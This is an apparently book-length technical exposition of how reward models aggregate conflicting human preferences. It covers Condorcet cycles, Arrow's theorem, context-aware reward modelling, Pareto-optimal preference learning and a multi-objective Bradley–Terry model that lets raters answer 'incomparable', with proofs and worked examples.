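Suppose a third of raters rank the painkiller replies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, and it has the same pattern as May's marriage partners, with raters in place of criteria. The fitted scores are all equal, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't tell a cycle from a three-way tie. Methods that treat policies as players in a game and train them directly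 on the pairwise preferences avoid this loss.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward *captures* majority preferences if r(x) > r(y) whenever a majority prefers reply x to reply y. They prove that, if no pair of replies is tied, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. No reward can capture a cycle, and without cycles, each reply's reward can be the number of other replies it beats by majority.

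However, a Bradley–Terry fit may not produce such a reward even when one exists. The five raters in the first example have no cycle, and any reward that ranks A above B above C matches their majority preferences, but the fit still puts B first.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at least one cycle almost certainly exists when there are many replies. They fix the number of raters, at three or more, and let the number of replies n grow. Each rater's strict ranking of all n replies is drawn independently. In the first version of the theorem, all rankings are equally likely, and the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

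A simple version of the argument uses three raters and the 1-in-18 chance of a cycle found for May's rule. If we divide n replies into groups of three that don't overlap, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 44% with 30 replies and 99.7% with 300. But the expected share of cyclic triples remains 1 in 18, however many replies there are.

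The second version of the theorem allows some replies to be better than others. Each rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next reply with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows. This excludes replies so bad that practically every rater rejects them, though real chatbots sometimes produce such replies.

### Arrow's theorem and options that aren't available

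Other ways of pooling the raters' rankings have problems too. Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions for every set of individual rankings:

- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everybody prefers x to y, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group ranking.
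- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the individuals rank x and y. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The proof is short if there are three raters and we require the rule to treat all raters and all options alike. By independence, the rule must then resolve every 2–1 split the same way. If it follows the majority, the raters in the Condorcet cycle produce a cyclic group ranking, and if it follows the minority, the cycle is reversed. Otherwise, every 2–1 split is a tie. Suppose two raters rank C above A+ above A, and the third ranks A+ above A above C. C then ties with both A+ and A, although everybody prefers A+ to A, so the group ranking isn't transitive, just as under the Pareto extension rule. Arrow's theorem is stronger because it rules out every rule except dictatorship, including those that favour some raters.

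Majority voting satisfies independence but can produce cycles. The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. In the five raters' vote, A always wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% without C, 70% with C, and 80% with two copies of C. Adding C therefore moves B ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues point out that this sensitivity to copies is a practical problem for chatbots, because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. One proposed solution gives less weight to replies that have many close neighbours.

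Peitler and Schlag argue that independence is too strict, because options that nobody can choose may still provide useful context. They take an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under option x, four get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each, and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer x. Further options, in which one of the four dies instead, are unavailable, but they show how little one extra toy matters to those children compared with what the fifth stands to lose.

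Their weaker condition lets the group ranking depend on preferences over such unavailable options. The ranking still can't depend on options that add nothing new, meaning those that each person finds as good as some lottery over the remaining options. Together with their other axioms, this condition leads to the sum of utilities introduced earlier, in which each person's worst conceivable option has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. The four children then each give x a utility of 1 and y slightly less, while the fifth gives x 0 and y almost 1. The total is 4 for x and nearly 5 for y.

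The Borda count is a crude version of the same idea. For each rater, it scores a reply by the share of the other replies that it beats. But this score depends on which replies the developer happened to sample, and it measures how strongly a rater prefers one reply to another only by the number of replies ranked between them. Peitler and Schlag's rule needs people's preferences over lotteries, which ordinary comparisons don't reveal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The developer of the college chatbot would have to ask students a different kind of question to learn how much the grants matter to them.

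### Richer representations and the number of cycles

A reward model usually consists of a language model that turns each reply into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and a final layer that turns this list into a score. Replies with the same representation get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a richer representation solves one problem and exposes another. They split the reward model's *excess loss*, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast of the raters' choices, into two parts:

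- The *embedding loss* comes from giving the same representation to replies that raters distinguish.
- The *agreement cost* comes from preferences that no single score per reply can reproduce, even if the representation distinguishes all the replies.

Suppose two thirds of raters prefer reply A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the representation doesn't distinguish A from C, the best model gives all three replies the same score. Its excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A more detailed representation that distinguishes all three replies reveals the cycle but doesn't make it easier to fit. The best scores are still equal and the excess loss is still about 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

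Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the representation became richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

A richer representation can't raise a model's lowest possible loss, even when raters disagree, because the model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before. If the total loss rises, the cause must be something else, such as how the scores were fitted or which scores were allowed. It is safer to conclude only that a larger language model can't remove the loss that comes from fitting one reward to raters who disagree.

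A rising agreement cost doesn't prove that there are many cycles either. Suppose 60% of raters prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z, and 60% prefer x to z. These preferences are transitive, but under the Bradley–Terry model the first two figures imply that about 69% prefer x to z, so there is an agreement cost without a cycle.

Real preference data may contain few cycles. In Makhijani and Ugander's joke data, for example, far fewer than 1 in 18 triples were cyclic. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' theorem, which shows only that at least one cycle is likely to exist. Liu and colleagues also simulated how often three replies would form a cycle by drawing at random the share of raters who hold each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle, but there is no reason to think real opinions are distributed this way.

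Cycles in chatbot data are hard to count directly because several raters would have to judge all three pairs among the same three replies, and RLHF datasets usually contain only scattered comparisons. People's preferences about jokes and sushi are also a poor guide to questions on which their values conflict, such as how a chatbot should balance safety against helpfulness.

Even a common cycle may be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies form a cycle but a majority prefers a fourth reply to each of them. A chatbot that always gives the fourth reply satisfies the majority despite the cycle. Cycles matter most among the best replies, because training makes those replies more likely.

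If cycles turn out to be rare, that mainly weakens the argument from Liu and colleagues' theorem against reward models. The other failures can occur without cycles, because majority preferences are transitive both among the five raters whose favourite reply loses and in the example where a reply scores below one that it dominates.

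## Reward models that are told the context

A reward model that sees only the three painkiller replies can't reproduce the cycle among them, which mixes labels from two contexts: "B over A" and "C over B" come from comparing helpfulness, and "A over C" from comparing safety. A model that also receives the context can, because it may score each reply differently in each context:

| Context | A (refusal) | B (general advice) | C (full answer) |
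|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Helpfulness first | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is a transitive ranking, and together they reproduce all three labels.

Telling a reward model the context works best when the context comes from the question or the person asking it. In the threshold rule that produced the cycle, the context depends on the gap between two replies, so it changes from pair to pair. But a chatbot that has to pick one of the three replies needs a single context for all of them. It will choose A under "safety first" and C under "helpfulness first", and the threshold rule gives no reason to prefer either context.

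### Settling the context first

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose first settling the context, then judging which reply is better in that context. They note that raters often agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and they attribute much of the disagreement to prompts that leave the context open. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

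Let u((x, z), y) be the utility of reply y to prompt x in context z, and let p(z | x) be the probability of that context given the prompt. If the context is uncertain, the utility of the reply is the average

u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) u((x, z), y), summed over the contexts z.

Averaging the rewards across contexts, weighted by each context's probability, is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's with contexts as the objectives, so it ranks the replies transitively. A single reward model fitted to the pooled labels would follow the Borda count instead. A developer who models each context separately can choose either way of combining them, or let a selected panel of people decide.

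The two steps can go wrong separately. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two replies and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. Let Δ_z and Δ̂_z be the same quantities in context z, and let p̂ be the model's probabilities for the contexts. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z | x) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|.

The first sum is the error in comparing the replies once the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. The bound follows from writing Δ − Δ̂ as Σ pΔ_z − Σ p̂Δ̂_z, adding and subtracting Σ pΔ̂_z, and applying the triangle inequality.

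Suppose the refusal A is better than the full answer C by 1.2 units for an ordinary user and worse by 1.2 for a doctor. The reward model's estimates of these differences are close, at 1 and −1. An ordinary user asks the question, but the reward model assigns probability 1 to the user being a doctor, so its estimate is −1 instead of 1.2. Of this 2.2 error, 0.2 comes from the inaccurate comparison and 2 from the wrong context. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimate implies a 73% chance that the user prefers C, when the true chance is 23%. If the reward model had given the two kinds of user equal probability, its estimate would have been 0 and its error 1.2.

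A wrong guess therefore does the most harm where the context matters most, and making the model better at comparing replies within a context doesn't reduce that harm.

A more specific context makes the replies easier to compare, but is itself harder to guess. With no context, there is nothing to guess. If the context states which reply is right, the comparison is trivial, but working out the context is as hard as answering the prompt.

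### Replies that change places

The two-step method needs a model that pays attention to the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the same two replies to a prompt change places when the context changes. They call it *reasonable preference reversal*, and built it in five steps:

1. They collected 42,000 prompts without an explicitly correct answer.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good replies for each prompt, so that each criterion favoured a different reply. The criteria were not supposed to be direct opposites, such as brevity and detail.
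3. GPT-4 Turbo checked the results, with instructions to reject doubtful cases.
4. For each criterion, it wrote a short scenario that implied the criterion without stating it.
5. After another check, the researchers kept only complete pairs. This left 10,167 for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is the economic impact on the food industry. In the matching scenarios, one student is writing for a nutrition class and another is preparing for a business competition.

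Each reply is better on one of the two criteria, so the replies are incomparable. Both orders appear equally often, so a model that ignores the context will be right about half the time. The researchers checked the labels by answering 100 questions of each kind without seeing the intended answers. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

They then trained an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on these data and some general preference data. The table shows how often several models picked the right reply when given the context. The last column shows results on a separate dataset with a similar structure, in which the context is an instruction to the chatbot.

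| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Separate dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model before this training | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model afterwards | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The first two columns favor the trained model, because its training data came from the same source as the test. The trained model still leads by 10 percentage points on the separate dataset, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo was also at a disadvantage, because it rated each reply alone on a coarse scale and ties were broken at random. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models use context.

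The context sometimes had no effect on the models' ratings. Pitis and colleagues told models to rate bad replies above good ones, so the ratings should have contradicted the original human preferences almost every time. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings still matched those preferences in 39% of cases, and the newly trained model's ratings matched them in 52%.

Inferring the context was also difficult. On the same kind of conversations, the trained model agreed with users 77.2% of the time without any context, and only 78.1% of the time when GPT-4 guessed a suitable criterion from the prompt and the two replies. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which reply the user had preferred, but this is an optimistic upper limit, since a criterion written with knowledge of the user's choice may reveal that choice.

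A user's earlier choices are a more realistic source of context. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test data, and small samples of the training data, as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to infer each profile from some of the labelled training comparisons. The trained model's average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with a profile inferred from 2 comparisons, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. Real people may be harder to summarise, because the preferences of these invented users came from a one-paragraph description.

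### Later tests with users' past comparisons

Some later reward models take a user's past comparisons as input in the prompt instead of a written profile. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in the past comparisons. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite tastes, yet on average 86% of the models' originally correct predictions stayed the same.

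On one dataset, adding the comparisons raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, so the models were not simply ignoring them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions a user has asked before, instead of linking each label to the right reply.

To fix this, they adjust a small set of the model's weights for each user. Each past comparison shifts these weights so that the model scores replies like the preferred one higher and replies like the rejected one lower, so swapping the labels reverses the shift. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

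*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trained small models to infer a user's reward function from labelled comparisons in simulated data. The models did well on preferences like those in their training data but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Adding response times helped, as it did in the experiments on intransitive gambles.

### Comparing under stated weights

If the context is a set of weights on known objectives, the developer can tell the rater the weights. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains agents this way. The rater, called a *teacher*, sees two short stretches of behaviour, σ₀ and σ₁, and a weight vector w, and says which stretch is better under those weights. For a car, w might put 70% on safety and 30% on speed.

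The reward model predicts a separate reward for each objective at every step. If R̂(σ) is the vector of discounted totals over a stretch σ, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ₁ is

P(σ₁ over σ₀ | w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(R̂(σ₁) − R̂(σ₀)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. All the objectives share one discount factor, so fixed weights don't lead the agent to abandon its plans. Training repeats the following loop:

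1. The agent acts under some weight vector and stores its experience, with the rewards that the model predicts.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws 300 pairs of stretches and 10 weight vectors and asks the teacher about every pair under every vector, which makes 3,000 comparisons.
3. The program updates the reward model to fit the answers, then recalculates the rewards in the stored experience.
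4. The agent improves its policy, which takes the weights as an input.

Afterwards, a user can change the trade-off by entering new weights, without retraining the agent.

Mu and colleagues claim that preferences of this kind can recover the whole Pareto front. If the front is convex, every policy on it is best under some weights, so going through all the weights finds the whole front. If it isn't convex, weighted sums miss part of it, so they propose asking the teacher about one objective at a time and discarding any policy that another policy beats on every objective. This would keep a policy with scores (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum ranks above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). It would also keep some dominated policies, namely those that tie with a better policy on one objective.

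The second procedure compares every possible policy with every other, which is rarely practical. The training loop uses weighted sums, so the claim about non-convex fronts doesn't apply to the agents in the experiments.

The proofs also assume that the teacher's preferences are transitive under any given weights. They can reverse when the weights change but can't cycle while the weights stay the same. A person who ignored small differences in safety would violate this assumption, because stating the weights doesn't stop him from applying a threshold. Mu and colleagues leave intransitive teachers to future work.

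In their experiments, the teacher was a program that calculated its answers from the task's true rewards. They compared their agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and received the true rewards directly. They measured the average weighted reward over random weights and the *hypervolume*, which is the size of the region of score vectors that the agent's policies dominate, bounded below by a fixed reference point.

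| Task | Average weighted reward | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering fruit with six nutrients | about equal | higher |
| Collecting gold and gems while avoiding enemies | close to optimal | lower |
| Running an energy store | higher | about equal |
| Driving on a three-lane highway | higher | higher |

When an agent did better without the true rewards, the learned rewards were probably easier to train on, since the teacher's answers contain no information about the task that the true rewards lack. Mu and colleagues suggest that on the highway, the agent with the true rewards first learned to drive too aggressively and then had to recover from the effects of collisions. The experiments don't show whether people could replace the program as the teacher. The program made no mistakes and answered thousands of questions, while a person would have to judge the same two stretches of driving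 under ten slightly different sets of weights.

### When nobody recorded the context

Most existing preference data contain neither weights nor criteria. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) propose a method for such data called *Pareto Optimal Preference Learning* (POPL), which treats each comparison as a separate objective. A reward function *passes* a comparison if it gives the preferred option the higher score. One reward function dominates another if it passes every comparison that the other passes and at least one more. POPL keeps a varied set of undominated reward functions rather than a single best one, in the hope that the set will include one that fits each group of raters.

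The method starts with a random population of reward functions and uses *lexicase selection* to choose which to keep:

1. Put the comparisons in random order.
2. Go through them one by one, each time discarding the reward functions that fail. If all the remaining functions fail a comparison, skip it.
3. Stop when one function is left or the comparisons run out. If several are left, pick one at random.
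4. Repeat with new random orders until there is a full new population.
5. Add random noise to every function and start again.

No other function in the current population dominates the selected one. A dominating function would survive every comparison that the selected one survives, and would eliminate it at the first comparison that only the dominating function passes. A function outside the population might still dominate the selected one.

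Suppose first that POPL is given the three labels from the cycle and that every candidate is a weighted sum of safety and helpfulness. B's scores lie halfway between A's and C's, so the only possible rankings, apart from a three-way tie, are A, B, C and C, B, A. The first agrees with the label "A over C", and the second agrees with "B over A" and "C over B". Neither dominates the other, so POPL can keep both and recover the rankings of the two original contexts. The label that comes first decides each selection, and two of the three favor C, B, A, so that ranking is selected about two thirds of the time.

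The outcome changes if the candidates can rank the replies in any order. The ranking A, C, B passes both "A over C" and "C over B", so it dominates the safety-first ranking A, B, C, which passes only "A over C". POPL would then discard the safety-first ranking, which somebody holds, and keep a ranking that nobody holds. More labels bring back the safety-first ranking without removing the rankings that nobody holds. If people in both contexts compare all three pairs, each of the six possible rankings passes exactly three of the six comparisons, so none dominates another.

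Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is undominated among all possible policies. Their proof assumes that any policy that passes all of a group's comparisons is best for that group. This assumption fails when the group has compared too few pairs, as in the example with three labels. How well POPL works therefore depends on having enough comparisons from each group and on limiting the candidates to plausible reward functions.

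POPL was tested in four settings. In one, a simulation with two groups that disagreed about part of a scale, it recovered both groups' reward functions, while a Bayesian method recovered only one. In a grid world where one group wanted the agent to use the top door and the other the bottom door, POPL found policies for both. In simulated robot tasks, where one group valued speed and the other slow, safe movements, it generally served both groups better than the alternative methods and found better compromises.

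The fourth test used Anthropic's pooled data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers applied POPL to the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. They then scored each reply by its average reward across 100 of the resulting reward functions, or by its 10th-percentile reward to give more weight to the functions that assigned it low rewards.

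| Method | Scores the harmful reply higher | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL, average | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Predicted range of scores, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL made fewer dangerous mistakes than a single reward model but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness. The best version of the earlier method, which predicts a range of scores for each reply, did slightly better than POPL on both measures. But it doesn't record which scores belong to the same group, so it can't give each group its own policy.

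POPL's training data leaves out the user's context, so when the system is in use, it still needs information about a particular user to select the reward function that suits them. In the first simulation, the researchers made this selection using extra comparisons from each group, amounting to 2% of the training set.

### Who sets the context

Developers can set the context in advance. For one collection of test prompts, Pitis and colleagues wrote a criterion for each category, such as refusing to give dangerous responses. This raised their trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%. But somebody first had to assign each prompt to a category. Filing the painkiller question under safety favours the refusal, while filing it under medical advice may favour the full answer. If users choose the context instead, anybody can get the full answer by claiming to be a doctor.

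Even when the context is always clear, it may change during a task. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider a car that puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a town and smooth roads first in a construction zone. One way to plan its route is to find the best policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then use the policy for the context at the car's current location.

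The combined policy can send the car round in circles. Suppose the quickest route from the highway to the destination leads through a town. The highway policy takes the exit to the town. The town policy, which avoids pedestrians, turns back to the highway to take the long way round. The highway policy then takes the exit again, so the car never arrives. The preferences in each context are transitive, so the loop is in the car's behaviour rather than in the preferences.

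Rustagi and colleagues detect such loops by calculating whether the car can reach its destination from every location. If it can't, they recalculate the policy for whichever context involved ranks lowest in a priority order, keeping the actions in higher-priority contexts fixed. If the problem remains, they add further contexts to the recalculation. If the town has priority, the highway policy must account for the car turning back in town, so it chooses the long way round from the start. The method always finds a policy that can reach the destination from every location, if one exists. Rustagi (2025) reports in *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* that the method resolved every conflict in three simulated settings and in trials with mobile robots.

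Somebody also has to choose the priority order, and the check only tests whether the car arrives. Suppose the road out of town rejoins the highway past the last exit. The car then reaches its destination and passes the check, even though staying on the highway would have been faster, and safer because it avoids pedestrians.

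## Raters who may answer "incomparable"

Mu and colleagues told their teacher how to weigh the objectives, so every comparison had an answer. A developer can also leave out the weights and let raters say they can't rank two options. Drago and colleagues develop this idea under the name *comparison-based reinforcement learning*. The rater sees two stretches of behaviour, x and y, and says whether x is better, x is worse, the two are equal, or they are incomparable.

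Developers usually discard the pairs that a rater won't rank, as Paul Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Suppose a rater ranks two replies to the painkiller question only when one dominates the other. The refusal A, the improved refusal A+, the general advice B and the full answer C form six pairs, and the rater ranks only one of them, placing A+ above A. A developer who discards the other five learns that the extra sentence improves the refusal, but nothing about how the refusals compare with the other two replies.

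The discarded "incomparable" answers would have shown the developer where the objectives conflict. Letting raters answer "incomparable" may also make their other answers more consistent, although the experiments in which students could postpone a choice supported this only weakly.

A rater may also fail to rank two options because the question is unclear or some information is missing. Drago and colleagues set this case aside and treat "incomparable" as a sign of conflict between objectives. Other researchers ask for a separate comparison on each objective, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing one of four answers takes the rater less effort than making separate comparisons, but it gives the developer less information.

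### What the answers should look like

Suppose the rater gives each behaviour a utility on each of d objectives, and let δᵢ = uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) be the lead of x on objective i. A model of the rater turns these differences into a probability for each answer. Drago and colleagues require the most likely answer to be:

- "better" if x leads on every objective by the same, ever larger amount
- "worse" if x trails on every objective in the same way
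- "equal" as all the differences approach zero
- "incomparable" if x leads on some objectives and trails on others, with all the gaps equally large and growing

These requirements are weak because they concern only the most likely answer in extreme cases. But Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can meet them and also have a loss that is convex in the differences. The loss for an answer is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability. Without convexity, a search for the best fit may stop before finding it, as with the majority-vote model.

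The difficulty comes from the answer "incomparable". If two options differ by t on one objective and by −t on the other, the objectives conflict strongly when t is far from 0 in either direction, and the options are equal when t = 0. The loss for "incomparable" should therefore be higher near t = 0 than at large positive or negative t, but a convex function can't have this shape.

The full proof uses the fact that a convex function that approaches a finite limit in both directions must be constant. If a convex function rises anywhere, it keeps rising at least as steeply from there on, so it can't level off. Now suppose a model meets the four requirements and the loss for every answer is convex in t.

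1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is more than 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite limit. The loss is therefore constant, and so is the probability. Call it c.
2. At t = 0, "equal" is more likely than "incomparable", so c is less than 1/2.
3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it approached a positive limit at one end, its loss could not rise towards that end. "Equal" would then be at least as likely there as at t = 0, where its probability is more than c, but "incomparable" must be the most likely answer at the ends.
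4. At the ends, "better" and "worse" therefore share a probability of 1 − c. Each has less than c, so each has more than 1 − 2c, which is positive. Their losses approach finite limits too, so their probabilities are also constant.
5. The probability of "equal" is whatever remains, so it is constant as well. It is zero at the ends and therefore zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

Makhijani and Ugander's majority-vote model has a non-convex loss because it allows cycles. Here the loss is non-convex because a rater declines to rank some pairs, even if all the rankings the rater does give are consistent.

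*Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, an earlier master's thesis by Bianconi, one of the authors, keeps the loss convex by giving up some of the requirements. It gives "incomparable" a constant score and drops the answer "equal". The model then depends only on the sum of the differences, so it treats a pair on which the objectives conflict strongly like a pair that is equal. When fitted, it tends to learn the same reward for every objective.

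### The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model

Drago and colleagues accept a non-convex loss and propose a model that gives each answer a score:

- better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- worse: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ √((δ₁ − δ̄)² + … + (δ_d − δ̄)²) + β

Here δ̄ is the average of the differences. The square root measures their spread, which is zero when x leads by the same amount on every objective. With two objectives, it equals |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The constants α and β describe how readily the rater answers "equal" and "incomparable", and γ is the rater's sensitivity to conflict. The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores.

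The model meets the four requirements for two objectives when α is above zero and β is at or below zero, for any positive γ. With a single objective, the spread is always zero. If α and β are also set to minus infinity, which removes the answers "equal" and "incomparable", the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The table shows the probabilities for two objectives, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1. Each pair of differences is given as (safety, helpfulness).

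| Pair | Differences | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compared with B | (1, −1) | 13% | 13% | 21% | 53% |
| A compared with C | (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| One point better on both | (1, 1) | 47% | 6% | 29% | 17% |
| Two points safer, equally helpful | (2, 0) | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |

For A and B, the scores are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.41. Raising e to these powers gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 4.11, which add up to 7.76, so the probability of "incomparable" is 4.11 / 7.76, or 0.53. Replacing B with C doubles the conflict with A and raises this probability to 0.82.

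The last row shows a problem, because the most likely answer is "incomparable" even though the first reply dominates the second. The spread depends on how much the differences vary in size, even if none is negative. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, a dominating option is always more likely to be rated "better" than "incomparable" if γ is below 1/√2 (about 0.71). With γ = 0.5, the last row becomes 40% for "better" and 30% for "incomparable", while A and C are still rated incomparable 53% of the time.

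With three objectives, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61. Below this range, the model can output "better" even when x is far worse on one objective, because x's lead on the other two outweighs the spread. With four or more objectives, no value of γ avoids both errors.

The scores also determine what the rater's clear preferences reveal. The scores for "better" and "worse" differ by exactly δ₁ + … + δ_d, so

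P(better) / P(worse) = e^(δ₁ + … + δ_d).

When raters state a preference, their choices follow an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each option's score is the sum of its utilities. A developer who discards the "incomparable" answers can learn this sum but not the individual objectives that make it up.

The model also can't produce a cycle in which "better" is more likely than "worse" at every step, because the sums put all the options in a single order. A, B and C each have a sum of 6, so the model predicts that the few clear preferences among them will split evenly. Someone who ranks the three replies in a cycle by the threshold rule never answers "incomparable", and the model would treat that person's answers as noise.

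### How much data the model needs

In the analysis by Drago and colleagues, k known features describe each behaviour, such as how often the agent visits each place. The utility on each objective is a weighted sum of the features, and the task is to learn the weights. They measure the error D by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the answers match the true ones. If the rater follows the model and the program finds the best possible fit to N comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

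D ≤ Õ(R Λ d^(3/2) k √(log(1/ε) / N)).

R limits the size of the model's parameters, Λ limits how much the features of two behaviours can differ, and Õ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. Ignoring those factors, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

Because the loss isn't convex, the program may stop at a fit that is only better than its near neighbours. The guarantee for such a fit is

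D ≤ Õ(γ R Λ d^(3/2) k √(log(1/ε) / N) + γ R Λ √(dk) × P(incomparable)),

where γ is the rater's true sensitivity and P(incomparable) is the share of comparisons that the rater is expected to call incomparable. The second term doesn't shrink as N grows. It disappears if the rater never answers "incomparable", but then the comparisons contain no information about conflict.

This guarantee can be too loose to be useful. A model that gives every answer a probability of 25% never has an error above log 4, or about 1.39. With two objectives, 25 features, a sensitivity of 0.5 and the smallest values of R and Λ that the theorem allows, the proof's constant makes the second term about 7 times the share of incomparable pairs. If more than a fifth of pairs are incomparable, the bound exceeds the uninformed model's maximum error. Actual fits may be better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee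 it.

With two objectives, the program can avoid the problem by finding the best fit exactly. The spread is |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2, and the loss becomes convex once we fix the sign of δ₁ − δ₂ for every pair labelled "incomparable". The program can therefore solve a convex problem for each possible combination of signs and keep the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with N. Drago and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently for three or more objectives.

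### Which objectives the answers reveal

Even exact answer probabilities don't fully determine the objectives, because the probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and on γ times their spread.

With two objectives, little information is lost. The sum gives δ₁ + δ₂ and the spread gives |δ₁ − δ₂|, so we know the two differences for each pair but not which belongs to which objective. With enough varied comparisons, we can group the differences consistently across all pairs, and only the labels of the two objectives remain to be chosen. With 25 features, this takes at least 325 distinct feature differences. The developer can then look at the two learned rewards and decide which is safety and which is helpfulness.

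The size of the conflict is uncertain, because a sensitive rater who sees small conflicts gives the same answers as a less sensitive rater who sees large ones. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ at an assumed value γ₀ that is at least as high as the true one. Each learned objective then has the correct average component, but its departure from the average is multiplied by c = γ/γ₀, which shrinks it when γ₀ is too high.

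With three objectives, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1.73, −1.73) both sum to zero and have a spread of √6, or about 2.45, so they give the same answer probabilities. In the first, objective 1 conflicts with the other two. In the second, x and y are equal on objective 1, and objectives 2 and 3 conflict. A rotation that preserves the sum turns the first set of differences into the second. Applying it to the utilities of all behaviours doesn't change any answer probability, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help to tell the two solutions apart.

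### What this means for the Pareto front

To find the front, the developer trains policies on weighted sums of the learned rewards, using many different weights. The errors in the learned rewards change the weights. If the developer gives two learned objectives weights w and 1 − w, the agent actually maximises the true objectives with weights

1/2 + c(w − 1/2) and 1/2 − c(w − 1/2),

apart from a possible swap of the labels. If c = 1, the true weights run from 0 to 1, which is enough to recover a convex front. If c = 0.5, the true weights only range from 1/4 to 3/4. The policies found are still best under some weights, but one that is best only when safety has 90% of the weight is missing.

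Choosing γ₀ too low would be worse. If c = 2 and the developer puts all the weight on one learned objective, the true weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the agent tries to do badly on the second objective. This is why Drago and colleagues assume a high sensitivity when they don't know the true one.

With three objectives, every set of weights is a point in a triangle with equal weights at its centre. Policies trained with weights inside the largest circle that fits in the triangle are certain to be on the true front. The circle covers about 60% of the triangle. Outside it, a rotation can make one of the weights negative, and another policy may then beat the trained policy on all three objectives. If c = 1, the other policy can't beat it on all three by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

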